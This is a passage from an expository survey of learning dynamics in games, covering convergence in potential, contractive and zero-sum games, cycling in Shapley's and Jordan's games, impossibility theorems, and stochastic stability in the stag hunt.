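Many games with three or more strategies have no potential function. If such a game has an ESS in which every strategy is in use (an interior ESS), there is another way to prove convergence. Let s be the ESS and x the population state. The relative entropy between them, H, is the sum of sᵢ log(sᵢ/xᵢ). It is zero when x equals s and positive otherwise, so it works as a kind of distance. Under the replicator dynamic it always falls:

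1. Only the xᵢ change, so H changes at a rate equal to minus the sum of sᵢ times the growth rate of xᵢ, meaning its rate of change divided by xᵢ.
2. That growth rate is uᵢ − ū, so H changes at the rate −[u(s, x) − u(x, x)].
3. Every strategy is in use at s, so all of them earn the same against s, and any other mix x does exactly as well against s as s does.
4. The first condition for an ESS is therefore a tie, and the second must hold: u(s, x) > u(x, x). So H falls until x reaches s.

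With 20% hawks, H is 0.51. The mix with two-thirds hawks would earn 1.267 against that population, whose own average is 0.94, so H falls at a rate of 0.327. If some strategy is missing from the population, H is infinite and the proof does not apply. From every other starting point, the population converges to the ESS.

This holds for the continuous equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in a standard version of the replicator dynamic with separate generations, a population may move away from an ESS because each step can overshoot.

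### Contractive games

Hofbauer and Sandholm extended these results to a class of games that they call stable and later authors call contractive. A game is contractive if, for any two population states x and y,

- sum over i of (yᵢ − xᵢ)(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

In words, when people switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they join improve by no more than those of the strategies they leave. The game is strictly contractive if the sum is negative whenever x and y differ. In hawk-dove, raising the hawk share by d lowers hawk's advantage over dove by 1.5d, so the sum is −1.5d² and the game is strictly contractive. For games played in random pairs within one population, being strictly contractive means that the payoff matrix is negative definite with respect to changes in the shares, and every such game with an interior ESS meets this condition.

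Ordinary congestion games are both potential games and contractive games. If drivers on one route delay drivers on another more than those drivers delay them, the game may no longer have a potential function, but a strictly contractive game stays strictly contractive after any small enough change in payoffs. Transport researchers used contractivity for this reason decades before Hofbauer and Sandholm.

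The Nash equilibria of a contractive game form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A strictly contractive game has only one. From any other state, a move in the direction of the payoffs never increases the distance to an equilibrium. But people need not move exactly in that direction, and a positive correlation between growth and payoffs is no longer enough for convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove this with an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which people favour strategies with above-average payoffs but almost ignore a strategy while the one it beats is doing well. For instance, they turn to rock only once scissors has stopped doing well. From many starting points, the population goes into a limit cycle.

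To rule out such cases, Hofbauer and Sandholm require that the pull of each strategy not depend systematically on how the others are doing. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to make the pull depend only on the strategy's own advantage over the average. They then construct a quantity that falls along every path. For the best-response dynamic, it is the highest available payoff minus the average payoff, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. This gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). In hawk-dove with 20% hawks, the gap is 1.5 − 0.94 = 0.56, and it falls at a rate of 1.52, well above the guaranteed minimum rate of 0.56.

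The Smith dynamic also leads to Nash equilibrium in every contractive game. The logit dynamic leads to a single resting point, which approaches the set of Nash equilibria as precision rises. The guarantee is weaker for the replicator dynamic, which converges in strictly contractive games. When the sum in the definition is always zero, the population can instead circle the equilibrium while the relative entropy stays constant.

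Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are on this borderline. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that every contractive game in which people meet only members of other populations is on it too. A game can therefore be strictly contractive only if people affect others in their own population, as drivers do when they share a road.

### Where fictitious play converges

George Brown conjectured in 1951 that when two people use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, the averages of their past choices always converge to equilibrium, and Julia Robinson proved it the same year. A later proof uses the best-response dynamic. Let x and y be the averages of the row and column player, and u(x, y) the row player's payoff, which the column player loses. Let a be the row player's best reply to y, and b the column player's best reply to x. The gap V = u(a, y) − u(x, b) is never negative, since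 u(x, y) lies between its two terms, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. As x moves towards a and y towards b:

1. u(a, y) changes at the rate u(a, b) − u(a, y).
2. u(x, b) changes at the rate u(a, b) − u(x, b).
3. Subtracting the second from the first, V changes at the rate −V, so it shrinks as e^(−t).

When a player's best reply changes, the old and new replies give the same payoff, so V does not jump. Fictitious play follows the same path in ever smaller steps, so its averages also approach equilibrium.

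The choices themselves may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match. If both start with heads and keep their last choice whenever there is a tie, the row player shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26, and each later run is 8 rounds longer than the last. The row player's share of heads is 23% after 13 rounds, 68% after 31, 37% after 57 and 41% after 133. These swings around one half shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The averages approach the equilibrium, but an opponent who noticed the runs could win almost every round.

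Matching pennies is typical of two-by-n games, in which one player has only two strategies. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes a theorem by Ulrich Berger that in these games almost every path of fictitious play ends either at a pure equilibrium or in a loop of four pairs of choices, and that in such a loop the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. The averages do not converge if a two-player game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy and play follows a stable loop of more than four pairs. Shapley's three-by-three game from 1964 has a loop of six.

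Fictitious play also converges in potential games. Biggar and Shames report that Berger extended this result to ordinal potential games, which don't require a function f, only that players who take turns improving their own payoffs can never return to where they began.

Even here, convergence of the averages can be misleading. In the coordination game that pays 1 for a match, for example, one player might start with A and the other with B, and both might repeat their last choice whenever A and B look equally good. The first player then chooses A, B, B, A, A, B, B and so on, and the other always makes the opposite choice. Both averages approach one half, the mixed equilibrium, where each player would earn 0.5 per round, but the players earn 0 in every round. Breaking ties at random would soon produce a match, after which both would keep making the same choice.

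### Supermodular games and the remaining gaps

In a supermodular game, strategies have an order, such as low to high effort, and higher choices by others make a higher choice more attractive. For example, extra work on a joint project is more worthwhile when colleagues also work hard. Such games often have several equilibria, so they need not be contractive. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain why people still tend to settle in them. Under the logit dynamic, a population that starts with higher choices than another stays higher, and results on order-preserving systems then imply that almost every path converges to a rest point. Fictitious play also converges in certain supermodular games.

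There is no comparable theory for games in general. One proposal for the replicator dynamic uses a graph with an arrow from one combination of pure strategies to another whenever a single player can gain by making that change. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. The simplest case is a pure equilibrium in which any player who switched alone would do worse. Every attractor, a minimal set of states that draws in all nearby paths, contains at least one sink equilibrium, and researchers had conjectured that each contains exactly one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved this with a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one attractor, so the arrows alone do not determine where learning ends up.

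### Dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the rest of the population does. One might expect any learning process to eliminate such strategies, even one that never settles.

The replicator dynamic eliminates dominated strategies. The logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ changes at the rate uᵢ − uⱼ, so if i always earns at least 0.1 less than j, the ratio shrinks by a factor of at least e (about 2.7) every 10 units of time. This holds even if play cycles forever, provided j was in use at the start. The best-response dynamic eliminates them faster, because nobody switches to a dominated strategy.

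Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that these are exceptions. They considered all dynamics that meet four conditions:

- The population's motion changes smoothly, without jumps, as payoffs and shares change.
- Growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated away from equilibrium.
- Only Nash equilibria are rest points.
- An unused strategy that is a best response gains users.

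For every such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The Smith dynamic meets the conditions, and so does imitation with a little direct experimentation.

For the Smith dynamic and its relatives, Hofbauer and Sandholm built the game from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, so that play keeps cycling. They added an exact copy of scissors and then lowered the copy's payoff slightly. Scissors dominates this "feeble twin", yet the twin's share of the population repeatedly rises above one sixth.

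The twin survives under the Smith dynamic because people keep switching to it from other strategies. Suppose its payoff is 0.01 lower than that of scissors. Whenever scissors does well, the twin does almost as well, so people leaving other strategies join the two in nearly equal numbers. Only about 1% of the twin's users move to scissors per unit of time, too few to offset these arrivals. Under the replicator dynamic, people join each strategy in proportion to the number already using it, so new arrivals don't restore the twin's share relative to scissors. The small disadvantage accumulates until the twin dies out.

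However, copying does not always eliminate dominated strategies. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) found plausible imitation rules that favour rare or common strategies and so let dominated ones persist.

Dominated strategies can survive under the four conditions only if play never settles. If the population converged, payoffs would converge too, and people would leave any strategy that was not optimal. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that people will avoid a dominated strategy if they recognise it, but doubt that people can always recognise one in a large game where they rarely see every payoff. Their numerical examples include dominated strategies that persist even though their payoffs are substantially lower than those of the strategies that dominate them.

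### Convergence by class of game

| game | dynamic | what converges |
|---|---|---|
| **potential** | replicator, best response, Smith | the population state, to a set of rest points that may depend on the start |
| **potential** | fictitious play | the averages of past choices |
| **strictly contractive, including those with an interior ESS** | replicator | the population state, if every strategy is in use at the start |
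| **contractive** | best response, Smith | the population state, to the set of Nash equilibria |
| **contractive** | logit | the population state, to a single point near the Nash equilibria if precision is high |
| **two-player zero-sum with a mixed equilibrium using every strategy** | replicator | only the time average |
| **two-player zero-sum** | fictitious play | the averages, though choices may keep cycling |
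| **two-by-n** | fictitious play | choices, at a pure equilibrium, or only the averages, in a loop of four |
| **supermodular** | logit | the population state, from almost every start |

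## Proofs that learning cycles

Outside the classes of games just described, the same equations can make a population cycle indefinitely. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and changing only the size of its payoffs can prevent a population from ever settling.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win pays a, a loss pays −b and a tie pays 0, with a and b both positive. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of a single population playing rock, paper and scissors. Rock then earns ax₃ − bx₂ on average, paper earns ax₁ − bx₃ and scissors earns ax₂ − bx₁. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of each share changes at the rate uᵢ − ū, so the logarithm of the product x₁x₂x₃ changes at the rate u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 3ū:

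1. The three payoffs add up to (a − b)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which is a − b.
2. When two different strategies meet, one player gains a and the other loses b. The average payoff ū is therefore (a − b)Q, where Q = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁.
3. The logarithm of the product therefore changes at the rate (a − b)(1 − 3Q).
4. The factor 1 − 3Q is half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is zero when all three are equal and positive otherwise.

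The product is largest at the equilibrium of one third each and zero when any strategy is missing. If a exceeds b, the product keeps rising and the population spirals into the equilibrium. If a equals b, the product stays constant and the population repeats a closed loop. If b exceeds a, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals out.

If a = 1 and b = 2 and nearly everyone plays rock, paper grows at rate 1 while scissors shrinks at rate 2. Once paper has taken over, scissors must grow back from its low level, which takes twice as long as the rock phase lasted. In general, each phase is b/a times as long as the one before, so the time average never settles. At the end of a late rock phase, rock has dominated for about four sevenths of the time so far, scissors for two sevenths and paper for one seventh. At the end of the next phase, paper has dominated for about four sevenths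 of the time.

### Unequal payoffs

When wins and losses vary in size between pairs of strategies, a population following the best-response dynamic settles if the product of the three wins is at least as large as the product of the three losses. Otherwise, it approaches a limit cycle.

The test works because M, the payoff of the current best response, always approaches 0 as e^(−t). While rock is the best response, the population moves towards all rock, so rock's payoff moves towards 0, which is what rock earns against itself. The same holds for paper and scissors. M is lowest at the mixed equilibrium, where all three strategies earn the same amount, v. This amount equals the product of the wins minus the product of the losses, divided by a positive number. If v is positive, M falls until it reaches v, and the population is then at equilibrium. If v is zero, the population approaches equilibrium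 without reaching it. If v is negative, M stays away from v as it approaches 0, and the population ends up circling a triangle of states in which the best response earns the same as a tie.

*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) compares two similar rock-paper-scissors games. In game A, the wins are 2, 3 and 3 and every loss is 1. The equilibrium is 41% rock, 31% paper and 28% scissors, with an average payoff of 17/32, and the population settles. In game B, every win is 1 and the losses are 2, 3 and 3. The equilibrium is 28% rock, 31% paper and 41% scissors, with an average payoff of −17/32, and the population cycles.

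### The games of Shapley and Jordan

In 1964, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found the first game in which fictitious play fails to converge. In a simple version, two players each choose A, B or C. The row player gets 1 for choosing the same letter as the column player. The column player gets 1 for choosing the letter after the row player's, with A following C. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time and get an average payoff of one third.

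Suppose both players start with A and keep their last choice when there is a tie. The column player soon moves to B, the row player follows, the column player moves on to C, and so on through a loop of six pairs of choices. The first eight runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Later runs approach 1.47 times the length of the one before, so each lap takes about ten times as long as the last. Each later run makes up about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends, and the row player's average use of each letter keeps swinging between 13% and 59%. In matching pennies, the swings in the averages faded because each run was only 8 rounds longer than the last. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a game of this kind from Shapley's starting choices and also found that the runs lengthened exponentially.

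Jordan's 1993 game has three players but only two choices each. In one version, the players sit in a circle and show heads or tails, and each gets 1 for differing from the player on the left. Unless all three coins match, exactly one player is losing. When that player switches, a neighbour starts to lose, so play cycles through six combinations.

Players in both games do better on the loop than at equilibrium. In Shapley's game, one of the two players earns 1 in every round of the loop, while their combined payoff at equilibrium averages two thirds. In Jordan's game, the combined payoff is 2 on the loop and 1.5 at equilibrium. Biggar and Shames cite a result that the gap can be arbitrarily large in games with the same structure.

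### The Shapley polygon and its time average

In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) gave the name Shapley polygon to the closed path that the best-response dynamic approaches in such games. In equal-payoff rock-paper-scissors with a = 1 and b = 2, the polygon is a triangle, and the three shares at each corner are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The time averages of the replicator dynamic had the same values at the end of each phase. More generally, the time averages of the replicator dynamic in many games behave in the long run like paths of the best-response dynamic, as Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) describe in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*.

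Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins used the Shapley polygon to predict average play. In ordinary fictitious play, each cycle takes longer than the last. If players gradually forget (a memory loss α above 0 in the EWA model), their beliefs cycle at a steady speed and average play converges. With little forgetting, it converges to a point near the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP).

The TASP is the fraction of a lap during which each strategy is the best response. In game B, paper becomes the best response when its share is 0.1 and remains so until its share reaches two thirds. Meanwhile, the combined share of the other strategies shrinks from 0.9 to one third, by a factor of 2.7. That takes ln 2.7 = 0.99 units of time out of 2.89 for the lap, or 34%. Rock is the best response for 29% of the lap and scissors for 37%.

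The TASP of game B is so close to its Nash equilibrium of 28%, 31% and 41% that one could hardly tell the two apart from average play. Benaïm and colleagues also construct a game in which the TASP and the Nash equilibrium are far apart.

### How noise removes cycles

The weaker response to small payoff differences under the logit dynamic can stop a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, small deviations from the equilibrium of one third each rotate around it and grow at the rate λ(b − a)/6 − 1. The first term comes from people following payoff differences, which push the population outwards when b exceeds a. The −1 comes from people giving up their old choices when they revise, which pulls the population back.

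The equilibrium is therefore stable below a critical precision of 6/(b − a). Above it, a small limit cycle appears around the equilibrium (a Hopf bifurcation). With a = 1 and b = 2, the critical precision is 6, and at λ = 7 each share swings about 6 percentage points either side of one third. As λ increases, the cycle approaches the Shapley triangle, on which each share swings between 14% and 57%. If a is at least as large as b, no precision produces a cycle.

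Doubling all the payoffs halves the critical precision, so the same people might settle when the stakes are low and cycle when they are high. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment with this design. It used two three-strategy games, one of which has an equilibrium that should be unstable only if payoffs are high enough. Finding no cycle in such a game does not necessarily refute the theory, since people's precision may have been too low.

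### How large steps keep cycles going

People who forget quickly change their beliefs in large steps, and can keep cycling even when the continuous equation predicts that they settle. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors adds 2 points and a loss subtracts 1, and everyone plays the best response to the same beliefs. If people remember only the last round, they repeat paper, scissors, rock forever. If each new round has a weight of one half in their beliefs, the probability they assign to each strategy cycles through 57%, 29% and 14%. With a weight of one tenth, it cycles through 37%, 33% and 30%. The cycle shrinks as the steps get smaller, but disappears only in the continuous limit.

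A hawk-dove population that learns by exponential weights overshoots its equilibrium once the step size ε exceeds 6. At ε = 8, the share of hawks alternates between about 38% and 95%. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) gives the general threshold for overshooting in games where two choices become steadily less attractive as more people make them.

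The average share of hawks remains two thirds, even when larger steps make play chaotic. This is because, much as in Friedman's car market, the log odds of playing hawk stay within limits, so the average payoff difference, 1 − 1.5h, must approach zero. Metaxas and Sapsis also study drivers who remember how dangerous a road has seemed. In that model, the equilibrium can be stable for populations that start nearby, while others cycle or behave chaotically indefinitely.

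### Recurrence and chaos

In a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, the replicator dynamic keeps the sum of the two players' relative entropies constant, so no strategy's probability approaches zero. The dynamic also preserves volume. If many pairs of players start from slightly different probabilities, the region they occupy, measured in log odds, may change shape but keeps the same volume. Together, these two properties imply that almost every pair returns close to its starting probabilities again and again, which is called Poincaré recurrence. Volume preservation also means that a fully mixed equilibrium between separate populations cannot attract all nearby starting points.

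A path can return close to its start without repeating a loop. Two numbers describe the state of Friedman's car market, and paths in a plane cannot cross, so each path there is a simple loop. Describing how two people play rock-paper-scissors takes four numbers, two for each player's probabilities. In 2002 Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed that the replicator dynamic can be chaotic in a zero-sum game of this kind. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) cite a later result showing that two players can even follow paths like those of the Lorenz system, the textbook example of chaos. They also point out that strong guarantees about time averages can hold whether play is periodic, recurrent or chaotic.

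### The impossibility theorem

These examples all concern particular revision rules, so some other rule might still reach equilibrium in every game. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell ruled this out for deterministic rules in which players know only their own payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, removed that restriction. They consider every dynamic in which the current state alone determines the next, without chance or jumps, and in which every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Their proof uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

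| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, which prevents any dynamic from converging. Milionis and colleagues define a dynamic as convergent if some quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them. Such a dynamic would eventually squeeze the whole space of mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop. No continuous motion can do this, because the tube has a hole that the space lacks.

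The definition of convergence requires more than that every path ends at an equilibrium. Suppose every point on a disc drifts upwards and stops at the rim. Every path ends on the rim, yet tiny pushes along it could carry a point from the top back to the bottom, where it would start to cross again. The quantity in the definition cannot exist here, because it would have to fall during the crossing and also be the same at both ends. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) say in a footnote to *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that dynamics that "just converge" do exist for the game in the table. The theorem therefore does not prove that some players must fail to reach equilibrium, although the 2023 article's informal summary suggests that it does.

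The game is also degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Every nondegenerate game has a convergent dynamic, in which players head straight for one chosen equilibrium and slow to a stop at any other on the way. But they would have to know that equilibrium in advance, so the dynamic doesn't explain how players find one. Milionis and colleagues extended the theorem to approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. This version covers a range of nondegenerate games, but it assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. In the 2022 version, the amount can be as large as 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

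For exact equilibria in nondegenerate games, the remaining obstacle is probably computation. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could always compute their next step efficiently and were guaranteed to converge, there would be a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Biggar and colleagues prove results of this kind for three families of dynamics, but the general conjecture is open. None of this applies to rules that involve chance. Even players who jump to random strategies eventually get close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

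### Sink equilibria and stable cycles

Play need not reach a Nash equilibrium. The preference graph, whose arrows show profitable changes by one player, helps theorists work out where play goes instead. The only sink equilibrium is the loop of six pairs in Shapley's game and the loop of six combinations in Jordan's game.

In Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2025 counterexamples, one attractor contains two sink equilibria. This happens because players can change their behaviour at the same time, which the arrows do not represent. The three-player example contains a smaller game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets a payoff of 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From all 0s, the arrows in this smaller game lead to a single 1 and stop there. But if all three play 1 with the same small probability w, then w changes at the rate w(1 − w)(2w − 1)². It rises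 to one half, and a slight push beyond that leads all three players to 1. The full game has extra strategies that place all 0s and all 1s in different sink equilibria, so a single attractor has to contain both.

Players reach all 1s in this way only if their probabilities match exactly. From almost every other starting point close to all 0s, the smaller game ends with a single 1. The counterexample therefore matters more for the exact definition of an attractor than for where most players end up. For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition that guarantees a sink equilibrium is an attractor. It can be checked on two-by-two parts of the game, and zero-sum games, potential games and Shapley's game with equal payoffs all meet it.

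In 2026 Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a loop of choices is stable under the best-response dynamic if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic. A loop is stable if players starting anywhere in a whole region follow it and approach the same pattern. The two dynamics agree because both can be written in terms of the total payoff each strategy would have earned so far. Best responders choose the strategy with the highest total, while the replicator dynamic gives each strategy a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. As the totals grow further apart, the replicator dynamic gives nearly all the probability to the strategy with the highest total, so the two rules become almost the same.

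The proof also provides a test for any proposed loop:

1. Between two switches, the totals grow at constant rates. Multiplying the totals at one switch by a matrix gives the totals at the next.
2. The product of these matrices covers one full lap.
3. The loop is stable if this product has a real eigenvalue that is above 1 and larger in size than all the others, and if players starting from the matching totals really do follow the loop and spend some time at each combination.

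The eigenvalue is the factor by which each lap is longer than the last, about 9.9 in Shapley's game. In matching pennies it is 1, so there are many loops side by side and none attracts the others. A computer can run the test in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game and the length of the loop, but it is not known whether it can find a stable loop as quickly. A loop longer than four that is a sink equilibrium is always stable, so it doesn't need the test. This explains why the cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games survive changes in the payoffs that leave all the arrows the same.

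### Long-run outcomes as the solution of a game

In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose treating the long-run outcomes of the dynamics, instead of Nash equilibria, as the solution of a game. They use chain recurrent states, which are states the dynamics can return to if given arbitrarily small pushes. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) suggest a version that is easier to compute, where the solution is the probability of ending up in each sink equilibrium from a given distribution of starting points. When a game is given as a full payoff table, a computer can find its sink equilibria in time almost proportional to the size of the table.

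Part of the case for the proposal is that equilibria can describe learners badly. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard measure of how much worse off selfish choices can leave a group, which uses the worst Nash equilibrium. In some congestion games, learning moves players away from that equilibrium, so the measure describes an outcome they would be unlikely to produce.

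However, long-run outcomes can be too vague to replace equilibrium. When a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy, the sink equilibrium contains every combination of choices. In matching pennies, the sink equilibrium therefore rules out nothing, whereas the Nash equilibrium correctly gives the time average under both fictitious play and the replicator dynamic. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game whose only attractor is the entire space of mixed strategies, even though the replicator dynamic always eliminates a dominated strategy if every strategy is in use at the start.

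The proposal also makes the solution depend on how people learn, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends only on the payoffs. The 2026 theorem weakens this objection for stable cycles, but only for two dynamics. Under logit choice, a cycle may disappear when precision is low, and large steps may create one. The proposal is most convincing for games like Shapley's, where the loop is short and its order does not depend on exact payoffs. Even there, the average an observer would see depends on how quickly players forget, which has to be estimated from data on real people.

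## Learning from one's own payoffs, with rare experiments and mistakes

A population that follows a deterministic equation stays at a strict equilibrium once it gets there. Real people occasionally make mistakes or try something new, and if they keep doing so, no equilibrium lasts forever. The main question then is where play spends most of its time. Chance also lets players find an equilibrium with very little information, sometimes only their own payoffs.

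### Counting mistakes

In a stag hunt, two people each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Choosing stag yields a payoff of 4 if the other person also chooses stag and 0 if not, while choosing hare always yields 3. It is a strict equilibrium for both to choose stag or for both to choose hare, and both are better off when they choose stag. But choosing stag is better only for someone who expects others to choose it more than three quarters of the time.

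Suppose 20 people each play all 19 others and revise one at a time in random order. Whoever revises picks the best response to the others' current choices with probability 1 − ε, and the other action by mistake with probability ε. Stag is the best response only if at least 15 of the 19 others play it, since 4 × 15/19 is 3.16 but 4 × 14/19 is only 2.95. The two equilibria therefore differ in how many mistakes it takes to leave them:

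- **From all-hare, 15 mistakes.** With fewer stag players than that, everyone who revises correctly chooses hare.
- **From all-stag, 5 mistakes.** Each remaining stag player then sees only 14 others playing stag and prefers hare.

When ε is small, the first event has a probability of order ε¹⁵ and the second of order ε⁵, so the population is far more likely to leave all-stag than all-hare. In this example, the ratio of time spent at all-stag to time spent at all-hare is exactly (ε/(1 − ε))¹⁰. Even if one revision in ten is a mistake, the population spends about 3.5 billion times as long at all-hare as at all-stag.

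Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) used this kind of argument to choose between equilibria in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there stays above zero as the mistake rate approaches zero. In games like the stag hunt, that state is the risk-dominant equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best response to a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting hare earns 3 and hunting stag earns 2 on average, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where everyone hunts hare.

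### How long it takes, and where mistakes come from

A group may take too long to reach the predicted all-hare outcome. With a 10% mistake rate, a group at all-stag passes the tipping point after about 280 revisions on average, or 14 per person. With a 1% rate, it takes about 4.2 million revisions, more than 200,000 per person. When mistakes are rarer, the theory predicts all-hare more strongly, but a group that starts at all-stag also stays there longer. Larger groups take longer still, since a group of 200 would need about 50 mistakes to pass the tipping point.

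In 1993 the economist Glenn Ellison showed that the wait can be much shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. If the 20 players form a circle and each plays only the two people beside them, someone with one hare neighbour averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare. One player who chooses hare by mistake can therefore convert both neighbours, who can convert theirs. With 1% mistakes, the circle goes from all-stag to all-hare in roughly 350 revisions. Returning to all-stag requires a mistake by every second player, 10 in all, because stag is worthwhile only between two stag players. That is fewer than the 15 needed when everyone plays everyone, but the return would still take an extremely long time. Local interaction therefore mainly speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

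This reply does not address another objection, that mistakes may be more common in some states than in others. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that people have little reason to experiment when they are earning the highest payoff in the game. In the 20-player stag hunt, suppose the mistake rate is ε near all-hare but only εᵃ near all-stag. The probability of leaving all-stag is then of order ε⁵ᵃ, which is smaller than the ε¹⁵ for leaving all-hare if a is above 3. With mistake rates of 10% near all-hare and 0.1% near all-stag, all-stag becomes more than four times as common as all-hare.

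Bergin and Lipman prove a general version of this. Any long-run prediction of the process without mistakes is also the limit of some process with mistakes, if the mistake rates can depend on the state in a suitable way. Adding mistakes therefore does not by itself rule out any of those predictions. The result requires some mistake rates to approach zero faster than others. If the rate near all-stag were always a hundredth of the rate near all-hare, all-hare would still be the long-run prediction as both rates approached zero.

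Some plausible theories of mistakes strengthen the case for hare. If people make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff, as in logit choice, all-hare becomes even harder to leave, because the first person to try stag there loses 3, while the first to try hare at all-stag loses only 1. Satisfaction with a high payoff favors stag instead. Experimenters have used coordination games to study which effect matters more.

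### What players know about each other

The players in these models see what everyone else is doing. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) distinguishes two levels of information. Under an uncoupled rule, players know their own payoff table and see others' actions, but do not know others' payoffs. Under a payoff-only rule, players know only their own past actions and what these earned, and may not realise they are playing a game. Fictitious play is uncoupled, and Cross's reinforcement rule is payoff-only.

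Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem, mentioned in the last section, concerns uncoupled rules without chance, in which players' current mixes alone determine how those mixes change. Their example was a version of Jordan's three-player circle game, where everyone chooses heads half the time in the only equilibrium. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. If a player's neighbour chooses heads half the time, both choices pay the player the same. Any mix the player uses would then be part of an equilibrium for some payoffs of the other two.
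2. The player does not know those payoffs. A rule that reaches equilibrium in all these games must therefore leave the player's mix unchanged.
3. So players react to others' deviations from equilibrium but never correct their own. In the matrix that governs small deviations, every entry on the diagonal is zero.
4. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the rates at which deviations grow, and they add up to the sum of the diagonal. Since that sum is zero, the deviations cannot all shrink.

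One response is to aim for less than Nash equilibrium. Under regret matching, another rule of Hart and Mas-Colell's, players calculate each action's regret, which is how much more it would have earned them over all past rounds. They then choose among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to that regret. Young explains in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that the long-run frequencies of combinations of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these, nobody would do better on average by committing to a single action while the others kept playing as before. For example, two hawk-dove players could take turns at being the hawk. The guarantee covers only long-run frequencies. When Talebi simulated a version of regret matching in matching pennies, the frequencies over windows of 200 rounds remained unstable.

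### Searching at random

Another response is to let players search at random until they have no reason to change. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell gave a simple uncoupled rule for games with a pure equilibrium. If no player's action changed between the last two rounds, a player whose action was a best response repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. Once an equilibrium has occurred twice in a row, nobody changes action again. Two hawk-dove players need 10 rounds on average to settle. Ten players with two choices each and only one equilibrium would need about a million, because they have 1,024 possible combinations and must hit the right one twice in a row.

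Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that no uncoupled rule based only on a fixed number of recent rounds makes players' behaviour converge, even approximately, to equilibrium in every game.

Regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 2006, avoids this result because players also remember a randomly chosen plan. Each player repeats these steps:

1. Pick a mix of actions at random from a list, such as all mixes whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1.
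2. Use that mix for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Estimate how much more each single action would have earned over those rounds.
4. If the largest of these regrets is above a small tolerance, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the mix and run another test.

In the payoff-only version, players estimate the regrets by occasionally trying each action. If the tests are long enough, the list is fine enough and the tolerance is small enough, two players will be close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly all rounds of any finite game, even one with only mixed equilibria. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi extended the result to almost all games with more players.

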